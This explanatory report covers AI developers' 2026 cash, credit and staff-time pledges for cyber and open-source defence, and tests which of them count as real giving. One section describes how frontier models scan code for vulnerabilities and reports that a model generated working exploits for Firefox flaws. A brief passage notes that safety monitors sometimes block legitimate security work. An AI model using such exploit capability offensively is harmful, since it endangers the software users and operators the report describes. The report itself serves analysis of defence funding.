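# Voluntary Funding by AI Developers for Cyber and Societal Defence

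## What counts as voluntary giving for outside defence?

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Since 2023, some of them have given money and other help to outside defenders, meaning people and organisations outside the company that protect software, essential services, elections or public health. The amounts grew quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic promised organisations that secure widely used software up to $100 million in use of its own model, plus $4 million in cash (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced a $1 billion effort to help water utilities, local governments and others (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Most of what the two companies announced was use of their own products, so adding up such figures requires deciding what counts as giving.

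### How AI models find flaws, and who has to fix them

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its developers never intended, such as crash a machine or read private data. Finding one used to take a skilled person a good deal of time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use a model to find them. They put a program and its source code on a sealed-off machine and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to look for a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies where flaws might be, and runs the program to check. It then either reports how to reproduce a flaw or concludes that there is none. For a large program, the researchers run many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and use a final copy to filter out reports of trivial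 bugs. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Carlini also found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, using an older model and a fairly simple prompt.

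A report of this kind is as useful to an attacker as to the person fixing the program. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to exploit or patch flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, its skill at both came from the same general gains in coding and reasoning. When they gave an earlier model, Opus 4.6, a set of flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos Preview produced 181. They expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run but accept that attackers may have it for a while. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes a Politico report that gives some sign of this. In it, the European head of Palo Alto Networks puts incidents at about ten times the level of four months earlier. The company sells protection against such incidents,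 so the figure deserves some caution.

The people who have to fix the flaws are often short of money and time. Much of the world's software is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. Each program has a maintainer, often unpaid, who looks after it and decides which changes to accept. PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, depends on a small number of volunteers working in their free time, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), written after a PHP flaw in October 2026 led to outages across the web. The OpenSSL team told Poireault (2026), for *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to about 70. Duplicate reports add to the workload, because different researchers run the same tools on the same code.

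A person has to handle each report, which takes hours to days according to the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Reports rarely come with a fix, but fixing a flaw is usually quick once a maintainer has confirmed it. Skilled people's time is therefore scarcest for triage, the work of checking which reported flaws are real and serious enough to fix first. Ordinary contributions also take up this time. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, those running large projects named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly, as the company acknowledged in a progress report also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026).

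Water utilities and local governments run old, complicated systems, and OpenAI says many of them lack the budgets, tools and specialists that large companies have. OpenAI has a product to sell them, but its description is easy to believe. Even institutions that have the money can struggle to fix vulnerabilities. According to Poireault, banks told the security firm Chainguard that frontier models had found vulnerabilities the banks were not equipped to fix.

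### Three tests

Voluntary giving is cash, credits, access or labour that a developer gives outside defenders without being legally required to. A contribution must pass three tests to count, and any part the recipient pays for is excluded.

Under the recipient test, the help must go to someone outside the company, but the recipient need not be poor. Glasswing's launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which are all outside Anthropic and can afford their own security. Credits to them pass the test, but do much less for defenders who cannot pay than the same credits would if given to a volunteer project. A total that combines both kinds of credit hides this difference.

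The purpose test requires that the help protect people other than the giver. This protection can be indirect, as when a bank uses free credits to scan its own code and so protects its depositors. The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*), and perhaps it was, but help that brings good publicity can also get a browser patched. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives with any confidence, so the test is based on how the recipient uses the help, which they can observe.

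The legal test excludes anything the law requires the developer to provide. A gift made under political pressure is still voluntary, even if the giver hopes to prevent legislation. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, described such pressure to Axios in *IBM launches $5 billion AI push to combat cyber threats* (2026), saying that some people in the US government wanted the private sector to step up.

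### Four forms of giving, and the gap between promise and payment

Cash is the simplest form of giving, and the only one that recipients can spend on whatever is scarce, including paid hours for maintainers. Of Anthropic's $4 million, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which both work on open-source security, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects.

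Model credits are prepaid use of the giver's own models, valued in dollars at the giver's price. Anthropic set the price of using Mythos Preview after the credits ran out at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. At those rates, $100 million pays for four trillion tokens of input or 800 billion of output. Credits on that scale can pay for a great deal of code review, but not for anyone's wages. The dollar figure may differ a lot from both what the credits cost Anthropic and what they are worth to a recipient.

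Discounted or free access overlaps with credits, but it can include permission as well as a lower price. In April Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from general release, so outsiders could not have bought the access that Glasswing partners received. OpenAI also reserves its specialised security models for organisations it has approved. This permission may be valuable, but it has no price, so it should be recorded without a monetary value. Once a partner has used up its credits and pays the full rate, the developer is making a sale.

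Of the forms of giving, staff time is closest to what maintainers lack. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, contributed the work of checking AI findings. They went through thousands of raw findings and privately sent 99 checked reports to six open-source projects. Contractors' time also counts when the developer pays for it. Anthropic, for example, used six outside security firms to assess its model's findings before passing them on.

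With any of these forms, the sum a company announces (the commitment) may differ from the sum it pays out or the recipient uses (the disbursement). Anthropic's $4 million was a disbursement, since the company described the donations as already made when it announced them. Its "up to $100M" in credits was a ceiling. OpenAI's $1 billion is a commitment that the company wants defenders to use within six months, by early March 2027. In one passage of its announcement, OpenAI spreads the billion over subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, but in another it assigns the whole amount to subsidised access. Neither passage makes clear whether that access is counted at its full price or only at the value of the discount.

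### Hard cases

Safety work on a developer's own models fails the recipient test. In May, Anthropic was holding back models of the Mythos class because it believed no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. Money spent on building such safeguards protects the public, but none of it reaches an outside defender. Where a law requires the work, it also fails the legal test. Anthropic's scanning of more than 1,000 open-source projects passes the recipient test because the results go to the maintainers, even though Anthropic's own engineers and model do the work and the company itself relies on many of those projects.

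Grants to evaluate a developer's own models are harder to classify. Anthropic supported two benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which researchers use to measure how well AI models turn flaws into working attacks. The recipients are outsiders, and no law is known to have required the support. But a benchmark score doesn't fix anyone's software. It helps the public only if the developer or a government later acts on it, and in the meantime the developer learns about its own product. It seems best to list these grants separately from the defence total. Grants for tools that maintainers can run on their own code belong in that total.

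When a developer sells to a government at a discount, only the discount can count as giving, and only if the buyer uses the product for defence. Suppose a city pays $30,000 for security access that other customers buy at $100,000. The developer has given at most $70,000, and less if it would have had to cut the price anyway to win the contract. A discount on a chatbot for the city's planning office would not count, because the chatbot isn't used for defence. This matters for programmes such as Daybreak, because OpenAI uses that name for both subsidised help to water utilities and more than 35 products and services that its partners offer to enterprises.

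Political donations go to outsiders and are not legally required, but their purpose is to influence who governs or what governments decide. They therefore fail the purpose test, even when the candidate favours more spending on cyber defence. A grant to a group that helps voters recognise faked recordings would pass the test.

The largest figure in circulation is for Lightwell. In May 2026, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, announced a "$5 billion commitment" and more than 20,000 engineers to help enterprises secure open-source code. If the $5 billion were a gift, it would be more than four times Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises combined. The announcement gives no time period or breakdown for the sum. Axios reported that part of it goes toward the engineers, all of whom already worked for IBM. Spread evenly over 20,000 people, $5 billion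 is $250,000 each, so a few years of existing payroll could account for most of it.

IBM also sells the result. An IBM executive told Reuters that the service would be sold by subscription, with prices likely to depend on the number of software packages a client uses (Rooprai, in *IBM commits $5 billion to secure open-source software*). Red Hat's product page, *Lightwell*, now offers an annual subscription in two versions. Krishna has estimated the market for such protection at multiple billions of dollars, according to WatersTechnology's *IBM's 'multi-billion-dollar opportunity' securing open-source software*. On this evidence, the $5 billion is a business investment and should not be counted as voluntary giving.

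One part of Lightwell does look like a gift. IBM (2026) says that its engineers submit security fixes back to the original open-source projects, where anyone can use them for free. Those fixes pass all three tests and would count as staff time if IBM put a value on them. But a Red Hat executive explained in The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos* that paying members get the fixes first, and the company had not decided how long everyone else would wait.

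### Public goods and free-riding

Red Hat can charge for a head start but not, in the end, for the fix itself, because open-source software is close to a public good. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use does not use it up. Anyone can copy an open-source program, or a fix once the maintainers publish it, without leaving less for others. Firms would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist, according to a Harvard Business School estimate that Zorz (2026) cites in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Security fits the definition a little less well than code does, since a fix protects only the systems whose owners install it.

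Users of a public good can leave others to pay for it, which is called free-riding. Say a repair costs $100,000 and saves each of 50 companies $10,000. Together they would gain $500,000, but no single company gains enough to pay for the work alone, and each does best if the others pay. The repair may therefore never happen, even if every company acts in good faith. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery note that most users of open source never pay, according to Zorz's summary of their paper. The Apache Software Foundation took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income. Anthropic's $1.5 million gift equals more than 60% of Apache's income for that year. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, doubted that even the autumn's attacks would change users' habits, according to a Politico report quoted by Slashdot.

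Governments usually respond to free-riding by making people pay. For AI, a compulsory contribution would be a payment towards defence that the law requires developers to make, for example through a levy or a mandatory fund. A legal duty on developers to test their own models doesn't count, because it costs them money but sends none to outside defenders. Ordinary public spending doesn't count either, because taxpayers in general bear the cost, not just AI developers. For example, the White House launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 to coordinate the patching of vulnerabilities, and Poireault reports that the programme relies on the federal government's existing resources.

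## What have developers given to cyber defenders?

OpenAI's first programme for outside defenders, in June 2023, was a $1 million fund. Its September 2026 programme is nominally a thousand times larger. Anthropic promised up to $150 million in credits through three programmes between April and August 2026. The 2023 fund could pay cash, but nearly everything the two companies have promised since is use of their own models. Most of the figures below are commitments, because the companies have published much more about what they plan to give than about what defenders have used.

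### OpenAI's early grants

OpenAI called its 2023 fund the Cybersecurity Grant Program. It planned to award the money in steps of $10,000, as cash, API credits (which pay for using a model from inside other software) or an equivalent. The fund could support 100 projects at the smallest grant size. Applicants could propose almost any practical defensive tool. OpenAI suggested ideas such as automatic patching, decoy systems that trap attackers, and help moving old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors. It ruled out offensive work and favoured applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results publicly.

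The 2023 terms were unusually generous in form, if not in size, because a team could spend a cash grant on wages and everyone else could then use what the team built. But the programme also aimed to measure how good AI models are at cybersecurity. Grants for that purpose belong with the benchmark grants discussed earlier, outside the defence total, and OpenAI's launch terms did not divide the money between measurement and defence.

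OpenAI made the next commitment in February 2026, when *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced $10 million for the grant programme, this time only in API credits. The company also narrowed eligibility to teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The same announcement introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetting scheme that is separate from the grants. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and runs automated monitors for suspicious activity. These safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, because a request to find flaws in a piece of code could come from its owner or from an attacker. Trusted Access gives vetted users fewer interruptions. It provides permission rather than funding, and is also open to organisations that pay full price for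 their usage, such as a bank.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients of the credits in April. Socket and Semgrep work on securing the outside code that programs depend on. Calif and Trail of Bits pair AI models with human experts in vulnerability research. All four are specialist security firms, so maintainers and utilities benefit only through the work these firms do for them. OpenAI did not say how much each firm received.

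The April announcement also listed 17 companies that had joined Trusted Access, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and NVIDIA. OpenAI did not describe them as grant recipients, so the list is not evidence that the $10 million was being spent. OpenAI also gave the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. This access does not count towards the defence total either, because its purpose was to test OpenAI's own product.

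### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in credits for a much larger group. The 11 launch partners were three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four companies best known for hardware (NVIDIA, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. An even split of the full $100 million would give each organisation a little under $2 million. Anthropic did not publish the actual split, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to partners that could have paid without the credits.

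Partners could use the credits to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage attacks on their own systems to find weak points. In return, they were to share what they learned as far as they could. Individual maintainers could apply separately through a program called Claude for Open Source (Claude is Anthropic's family of models).

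Some of the credits have reached defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) reports that the company had provided credits to the open-source security foundations in Glasswing, but gives no amount. The only part of the project with a known payment is Anthropic's $4 million cash donation to open-source foundations.

Anthropic added members to the project in June, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* gave priority in later rounds to essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, in the US and abroad. In October the company moved existing members into one tier of its Cyber Verification Program, a vetting scheme similar to OpenAI's. The announcement on the project's page did not mention credits, so it is unclear whether members can still draw on the original $100 million.

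### Help for state and local governments

Glasswing mostly reached organisations with strong technical staff. In June 2026 Anthropic made a smaller offer to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, which needed more help. The offer was worth up to $15 million in credits, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. California and Texas had joined by the launch.

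Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, and bodies that oversee power, water or transit could receive more, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports a cap of 100 members. These terms are fairly consistent, since 100 awards of $100,000 would use $10 million and leave $5 million for the larger awards. With that cap, the programme can reach only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of local governments in the US.

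The two reports differ on which products the credits buy. GovTech named Mythos, while SC Media listed Claude Opus 4.8, the code scanner Claude Security and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic was selling Opus to ordinary customers, so credits for it mainly save a government money. Access to Mythos, which was not on general sale, could have been worth more.

By October, Anthropic had approached more than half of the US states, but reports differ on what those states received. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the company had "offered" them models and technical support. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that it had "given" them both. An offer that a state never took up would cost Anthropic nothing, so it is safer to treat the $15 million as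 a maximum until the company publishes the number of credits used.

### Credits for open-source security

Both companies also set up programmes for open-source projects over the summer. OpenAI's came under Daybreak, which began in May, according to *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Daybreak's two levels are Daybreak Blue, which uses OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks, such as checking whether an attack on a flaw works. In June OpenAI added Patch the Planet, which *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes as help for open-source projects. The dollar value of that help is unclear.

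Anthropic put a figure on its own programme. On August 21 it launched the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. Anthropic set out three uses for the grants:

- patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects
- automating the work of scanning and patching, in ways that other projects can copy
- redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work

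The third use could have the most lasting effect, because a safer design can prevent many flaws at once, whereas a patch removes only one and the next version of the program may introduce another. But a redesign takes months of skilled work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) pointed out that the fund helps only projects that already have people to use the credits.

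Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants and promised details of the first recipients within weeks. It does not appear to have named any by early December, more than three months later. It may have awarded grants privately, or the pilots may be delayed.

### OpenAI's $1 billion

Before making its largest pledge, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in free credits to states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems, along with access to Daybreak and technical help. It reported that teams used this support to review code and system settings, write patches and confirm that the fixes worked, without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI did not say how much of the $1 million they spent.

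The $1 billion followed on September 3, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced it to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. The money is for defenders with few resources, starting in the US. OpenAI gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

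Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit against OpenAI's own products, not cash. The six-month target means about $167 million a month. At that rate, OpenAI would give away more every three days than the roughly $12 million it had pledged in its earlier cyber programmes.

Small organisations would probably struggle to use so much so quickly. If each recipient used $100,000, the amount Anthropic offers smaller governments, OpenAI would need 10,000 recipients. In September it had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. An equal split of the $1 billion would give each of them $500,000. By comparison, Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000. A town's water utility would probably run out of code to scan,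 or staff to read the results, long before it ran out of credits.

OpenAI could still meet its pledge. Large grid operators and state governments have much more software than a small town, and tasks such as monitoring for suspicious activity use credits every day. OpenAI's figure may also include the cost of training and support. But reaching the target would require very wide participation, very heavy use by a few recipients, or a generous way of counting.

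As of early December, halfway through the six months, there is no public figure for how much defenders have used. OpenAI had approved the 2,000 organisations before it announced the commitment, so that number doesn't measure use since then. Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, together serving more than half of the US population, attended an OpenAI meeting in the week of the announcement. This suggests plenty of interest, but a utility can attend a meeting without opening an account.

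Organisations use OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form to explain what they protect and how credits would help, but submitting it does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access or any particular timeline. Open-source maintainers can register, but The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* noted that OpenAI had not defined which independent projects qualify. This is a problem for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone and has no organisation to apply on their behalf.

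OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives thousands of US public bodies, including hospitals and schools, shared warnings and help during attacks. The pilot gives a first group of government and water-system staff access to Daybreak, along with training and hands-on help. They learn to check findings, decide which matter most and coordinate the repairs. Axios pointed out that many such bodies also need more workers who understand the physical equipment they are defending. The pilot trains existing staff, so utilities would still have to hire these workers.

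OpenAI also said that it intended to extend the programme to partner countries. On September 23 it offered the government of Ukraine access to Daybreak for defending civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. Ukraine fits the purpose of the $1 billion programme, but it is unclear whether its use of Daybreak counts towards that sum.

### Anthropic's Cyber Mission

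On October 8, Anthropic launched its next programme, the Cyber Mission, without a headline funding figure. It is a long-term effort with two parts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although its partners had found many vulnerabilities.

One part, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, concerns operational technology, the controllers and industrial networks that run power grids, water systems and transport. Operators often cannot switch these systems off to repair them, so a known flaw can go unfixed for years. Anthropic is supplying models, threat research and engineers who work on site. The engineers may be the most valuable part of the offer, since many operators lack skilled staff.

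The help goes to 11 companies that already serve the operators, rather than to the operators themselves. These companies, which include Accenture, Deloitte, PwC, CrowdStrike and Rockwell Automation, will use it to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. There is a good case for this arrangement, because the companies know the equipment and already have the operators' trust. But consultancies and security firms normally charge for such work, and if Anthropic gives them free models while they charge their usual fees, some of the gift could end up as profit.

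Anthropic may not be giving its partners free access to its models. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the company had not specified whether partners would pay for access or who would cover the computing costs. The programme's value is therefore still unknown. If partners pay full price, only the engineers and research could count as giving, and only where Anthropic provides them free of charge.

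The other part of the Cyber Mission, OSS Scanner, is clearly free. Anthropic's strongest models regularly scan open-source projects that sign up. Each report explains a flaw, shows how an attacker could exploit it and suggests a fix. Anthropic sends the reports without human review, so some will be wrong.

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner because it had too few people to check the possible vulnerabilities its models found. According to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 in six months, but its reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of them. Some organisations had asked to see everything the models had found in their software, checked or not, and OSS Scanner gives them these findings faster.

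It also moves the work of triage from Anthropic to the maintainers, who are already short of time. This is much more defensible because projects must opt in. A well-staffed project may gladly accept some false alarms to get earlier warnings, while a lone volunteer can decline. Still, an unchecked report gives a project less than a checked one would. Constantin added that Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000, so a project harmed by a bad report or a faulty patch could recover very little.

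### Discounts for governments

Two other offers are so large that they would distort any total that included them. Both are agreements with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many purchases for the US government. Both companies extended the terms to state, local and tribal governments.

OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) set out the first, a week after the $1 billion pledge. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, governments pay no ChatGPT licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, and are charged half the usual price for what they use. Most of this is a discount on general office software, so it fails the purpose test. The exception is Daybreak Blue, which every verified government body can use at half price. Daybreak Red, which gives access to the more specialised models, stays at full price and is therefore an ordinary sale.

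The discount on Blue can count as giving, but it may already be included in the $1 billion commitment. OpenAI said that the agreement builds on that commitment, and state and local governments are eligible for both. If a county uses Blue at half price, it is unclear whether the discount comes out of the $1 billion or is additional to it, so adding the two could count the same help twice.

Anthropic followed in late October with a 40% discount on its main products. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the discounts would save the government $1 billion. This figure matches OpenAI's pledge but measures something different. To save $1 billion at 40% off, the government would have to buy products with a list price of $2.5 billion, and it would still pay Anthropic $1.5 billion. The agreement is a bulk discount for a large customer and covers any use of the products,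 from drafting letters to writing code, so the $1 billion should not count as a gift to cyber defence.

### The programmes compared

Without these discounts, the two companies' headline sums total about $1.17 billion, and OpenAI's September pledge makes up 86% of that. At most $5 million of the total is known to be cash, made up of Anthropic's $4 million and whatever part of the 2023 fund OpenAI paid in cash.

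Other developers also help outside defenders, so this is not a total for the industry. Google has tested open-source programs for free since 2016 through its OSS-Fuzz service, and Microsoft contributed staff time to the GitHub pilot described earlier. Neither contribution came with a pledged sum, so they would have to be counted differently.

| Date | Programme | Sum and form | Intended recipients | Named recipients | Known payment or use |
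|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | OpenAI, Cybersecurity Grant Program | $1M in cash, credits or equivalents | Practical defensive projects | Not named at launch | No figure at launch |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, same programme | $10M in credits | Teams with a record of fixing flaws | Socket, Semgrep, Calif, Trail of Bits | Recipients named without amounts |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100M in credits; $4M in cash | Organisations behind critical software | 11 launch partners; cash to open-source foundations | Cash paid; credits partly used, amount unknown |
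| June 2026 | Anthropic, programme for state and local governments | Up to $15M in credits | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | California, Texas | Support offered to more than half of states; amount used unknown |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, Patch the Planet | Value unclear | Open-source projects | Unclear | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35M in credits | Organisations that help maintainers | None found by early December | Unknown |
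| By September 2026 | OpenAI, help for attacked water systems | Up to $1M in credits, access and technical help | Affected states and utilities | Not named | Used, amount unknown |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1bn, mainly in subsidised access | Essential services and others with few resources | MS-ISAC, as pilot partner | Unknown halfway through the six months |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, access for Ukraine | Daybreak access, value unclear | Defenders of civilian infrastructure | Government of Ukraine | Unknown |
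| October 2026 | Anthropic, Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Models, engineers and research; price to partners unclear | Companies that protect infrastructure operators | 11 founding partners | Several partners already using Claude; value unknown |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, OSS Scanner | Free scans, no sum | Open-source projects that opt in | Not named at launch | Unknown |

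## What have they paid to open-source security foundations?

Model credits cannot pay anyone's wages, so outside defenders also need cash. Most of the cash that AI developers are known to have given for cyber defence has gone to nonprofit foundations that support open-source software. In 2026 the developers promised these foundations about $15.5 million, or $18 million if two very similar announcements by Anthropic describe separate gifts. Either sum is large relative to the foundations' usual budgets, though far smaller than the credits in OpenAI's $1 billion programme.

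### How a foundation spends the money

Many open-source projects are not legal entities, so a company that wants to pay for work on one may have nobody to sign a contract with. A foundation avoids this problem by holding money, hiring people and running shared servers for many projects. The Linux Foundation hosts two bodies that do this for security. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brings companies together to work on common tools, standards and training. It dates from 2020 and absorbed an industry fund set up after the Heartbleed bug of 2014. Alpha-Omega, which OpenSSF launched in February 2022, mainly makes grants.

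OpenSSF (2022) announced Alpha-Omega after a White House meeting on software security. Organisations had recently rushed to update their systems before attackers could exploit a flaw in Log4j, a component of many business applications. "Alpha" would help the most critical projects individually, for example by working out how someone might attack them, reviewing their code and fixing the problems found. "Omega" would automatically scan at least 10,000 other widely used projects, and analysts would check the findings before reporting them privately to maintainers.

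AI models have since made the scanning much cheaper, and the results have improved. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, told Poireault that maintainers used to struggle with low-quality reports but since the spring of 2026 have faced a flood of genuine ones. A project can try to discourage low-quality reports, as curl did in January when it stopped paying rewards for bug reports, but it can't safely ignore real flaws.

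In May 2026 Alpha-Omega began paying for people to deal with reports of security flaws. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes a programme of grants to the organisations behind programming languages and operating systems, each of which contracts a "security engineer in residence". The engineer checks incoming reports, explains the real ones to the maintainer, and helps to write and release the fix. Now 26 of these engineers work across 11 ecosystems (groups of projects built around one language or system), including Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. At the Rust Foundation, the engineer Jacob Finkelman built a database to work out which packages mattered most, scanned more than 200 of them, and worked with their owners to fix the valid findings. FreeBSD, an operating system, uses AI to help find flaws, but people write every patch by hand.

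Foundations also pay outside specialists to audit projects' code in depth. Alpha-Omega funded an audit of OpenSSL in 2023. Other grants go to package registries, the sites from which programmers download ready-made components. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account there can send a malicious update to everyone who uses the package. According to AWS, the Rust Foundation fully introduced Trusted Publishing on its registry in 2025 with Alpha-Omega's support. This system lets a project upload new versions with a credential that expires quickly, so there is no permanent one for an attacker to steal. One such change can protect thousands of projects, which makes registries an unusually good use of a small grant.

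Alpha-Omega hopes that its grants will be seed money. According to OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024), recipients had begun to pay for security staff from their own budgets and fundraising by the end of 2023. That is encouraging, but it works only for foundations that can raise money elsewhere. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a language common in telecoms, catalogued one vulnerability in January 2026 and 80 in August. Dan Janowski of the foundation wrote that the work needed sustained funding.

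### From $5 million to $12.5 million

Microsoft and Google started Alpha-Omega with $5 million and some of their staff. They had already joined Amazon, Facebook, Oracle and others in a recurring $10 million commitment to OpenSSF, according to VentureBeat's *Google and Microsoft back the Alpha-Omega Project to bolster software supply chain*. In May 2023 the two companies renewed their support for Alpha-Omega with $2.5 million each, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members, Veteran Cybersecurity Expert as General Manager*. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Amazon Web Services as a third donor.

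Alpha-Omega gave out nearly $6 million in 2024. In 2025 it put $5.8 million into 14 projects, according to OpenSSF (2026), while OpenSSF's technical council awarded a little over $660,000. By March 2026, Alpha-Omega had awarded more than $20 million in more than 70 grants, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That averages just under $300,000 a grant, enough to employ perhaps one or two experienced engineers for a year. AI developers did not supply all of this money, since Alpha-Omega's backers also include the bank Citi.

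The largest gift came on March 17, 2026, when Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI promised $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF together. At their 2025 rate, the two bodies would take nearly two years to give away that much. Anthropic and OpenAI were new members of Alpha-Omega. According to AWS, the donors earmarked the money to help open-source projects fix vulnerabilities faster, including by filtering out worthless reports.

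Projects need this help partly because of the donors' own products. In the announcement, Stormy Peters, who leads open-source strategy at AWS, described advanced models as both the source of the new challenges and the likely solution. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He thought OpenSSF had the people to help overworked maintainers with triage. His warning about grants is a good one, because a volunteer who receives a cheque still has to find and train someone to do the work.

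Microsoft, Google and AWS were already regular donors, so they might have given some of the $12.5 million even without the new appeal. If all three would have given $2.5 million each anyway, only the other $5 million was extra. AWS described its contribution as an increase, so the extra amount is probably more than $5 million, but it is unlikely to be the full $12.5 million.

### One gift from Anthropic, or two?

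Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which included $4 million in cash. Of this, $2.5 million was for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation. The March gift, in which Anthropic also took part, was for the same recipients and also went through the Linux Foundation, so adding the two announcements together may count the same money twice.

Neither Anthropic nor the Linux Foundation stated Anthropic's share of the $12.5 million. The seven names on the March list belong to five corporate groups, since Google owns Google DeepMind and Microsoft owns GitHub. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, list the donors as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft/GitHub and OpenAI. An equal split among the five would be $2.5 million each. AWS gave that amount, and Microsoft and Google had each given the same in 2023.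 This looks like the usual price of being a main funder, so Anthropic probably paid it too.

There is some evidence for two gifts. On the day Glasswing launched, Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, described the $2.5 million in a way that would lead most readers to think it was new, and his *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) did not mention the March pool. The rest of the $4 million, $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, appears to have been new, because Apache announced it that same day. Anthropic could also have decided to double its support after seeing what Mythos Preview could do.

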